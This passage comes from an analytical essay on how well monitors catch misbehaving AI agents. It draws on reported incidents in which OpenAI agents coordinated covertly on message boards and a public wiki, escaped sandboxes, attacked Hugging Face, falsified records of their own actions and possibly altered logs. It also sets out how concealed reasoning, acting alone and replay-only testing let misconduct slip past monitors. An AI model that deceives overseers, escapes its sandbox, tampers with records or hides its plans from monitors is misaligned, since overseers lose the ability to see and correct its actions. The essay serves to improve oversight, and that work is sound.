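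To check whether this set was complete, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent action that posted each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant board activity. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, it estimated that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of that activity.

This check resembles capture-recapture, and it is more convincing than OpenAI's comparison with employee reports. The messages came from a server's storage and the transcripts from the test system, so a message could survive even if its author's transcript was missing. But both sources concern the same board, so an agent that communicated only through another channel would appear in neither. METR found signs of other channels and judged from the transcripts that they carried a small minority of the communication, but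 OpenAI had selected most of those transcripts because the agents in them used the main board.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. A judge found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in 96 of them, about 7%. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because the judge missed several cases the investigators already knew about. The falsifications the judge found were small tests that were easy to spot, and more careful ones would be harder to find.

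Another result depended even more on the definition used. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, compared with earlier estimates of around 50% under looser criteria.

The transcripts were too long for people to read in six days, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR found no sign that the model had lied but couldn't rule it out.

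Safety filters can also interfere with such an investigation, because a judge that refuses to read dangerous material can leave out the runs an investigator is looking for. Filters hindered METR's analysis until OpenAI switched them off. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face had a similar problem with commercial models, so it used an open-weight model on its own hardware to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events.

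Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. The logs show that these tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, though they were only 22% of the benchmark. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. A company could treat this as a warning sign and give runs on apparently impossible tasks a higher chance of review, although the figure comes from a single incident.

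### Two other incidents

Outsiders also found agents using a public website as a message board. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found 18,000 messages on the German site DSEwiki, posted over six weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The activity began in May, and the researchers made it public on 4 September. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) adds that the agents kept posting after the site's administrator began deleting their pages.

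The messages carried 3,700 different names, but the number of agents may differ because one agent could have used several names and others could have posted without identifying themselves. The wiki is valuable for measuring a monitor because it is a record outside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could match a random sample of the messages to its own runs and check how many its monitors had flagged.

In a later case, in September, a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's own monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

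This is evidence that the monitors can work in time, because the event was not a planned test. But it happened in frontier training, which OpenAI watches most closely, and if the monitors had missed it, it would not be on record as a success. Recall calculated only from incidents that the monitors discovered would always be 100%, which repeats the error of partial verification.

Counting who discovered each of the three incidents doesn't measure recall either, because incidents become public only when an outsider notices them or a company chooses to disclose them. The count therefore leaves out any incident that nobody noticed.

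### Why replaying a known incident is a weak test

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its improved monitors running. NDTV Profit reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. An alert at that point in the real incident would have come more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay is good evidence that OpenAI has closed the gap that let this attack go unnoticed, but little evidence of how many other incidents the monitors would catch.

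OpenAI ran the replay after studying the incident. It says that while reviewing training runs it improved its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack, "using the hindsight of our investigation". Testing a monitor on behaviour its developers used to improve it is like testing a detector on its training examples.

The replay is also a single case. One incident caught out of one gives a 95% interval for recall from 2.5% to 100%.

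An attack by hundreds of agents is easier to notice than the same misconduct by one. A monitor that caught only 1% of misbehaving agents would have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of 700, if its misses were independent. The speed of the alert makes the result more impressive, because far fewer agents were involved in the first half hour. But the result doesn't show how well the monitor would detect an agent working alone.

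A replay of harmful activity can't measure false alarms. A developer can always catch a known incident by making the monitor more sensitive, so a successful replay means little without a count of the alerts that the same settings produce on ordinary traffic. False alarms already limit when OpenAI pages its staff. The July incident took place in evaluations, so under the October paging rules an alert at night would have waited until working hours. The 30-hour lead would probably still have left time to act, but a faster attack might not have.

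The replay also doesn't test whether people would have stopped the run. On 27 June, responders had a real alert, traced it to the right evaluation and found the message board, but the run continued. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run. It also expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false.

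OpenAI ran an earlier replay before restoring access to its long-running model, putting the model back into a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. But OpenAI explains in a footnote that the model won't necessarily attempt the same actions each time. If it behaves well in a replay, that replay doesn't test whether the monitor would catch the original misconduct. Replaying the recorded actions avoids this problem, but it can't show how an agent would act after a monitor interrupted it.

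A stronger test would take incidents that the monitor's developers have never seen, including some planted by a separate team, and mix them into ordinary traffic with the monitor at its normal settings. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. In those tests, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on two other versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI acknowledges that part of this advantage came from optimising the instructions for Sol.

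### When agents hide what they do

Chatbot users rarely try to hide from a researcher's classifier, but an agent working around a restriction may avoid leaving evidence. Monitoring that relies on the agent's written reasoning is also less complete if the agent can act without writing down its plans. The Stack reports that OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra does more without first putting it into words.

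Training can make this worse. If a model receives a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to conceal the misconduct instead of stopping. OpenAI has observed this effect, so it leaves the reward unchanged when a training example triggers its monitors, and keeps the example in training.

When AI agents conceal misconduct, a monitor catches a smaller share of it, so the number of flagged cases can fall even as misconduct becomes more common. The same can happen when a company raises a detector's threshold.

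Several monitoring layers that read the same transcript offer limited protection, because they all miss whatever it leaves out. Network logs and other system records are more independent. In OpenAI's system, the automated comparison with those records comes last and covers only cases that earlier layers have flagged. But ordinary security tools, which don't depend on a transcript, raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July.

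OpenAI could use such records to test how well its transcript monitors work. It could draw a random sample of unexplained network connections, trace each one to an agent's run and count how many of those runs the monitors had flagged. This would work only if the agents couldn't alter the records. By 19 July the agents had administrator access to the systems running Artifactory, so METR couldn't rule out that they had changed the message board before OpenAI copied it.
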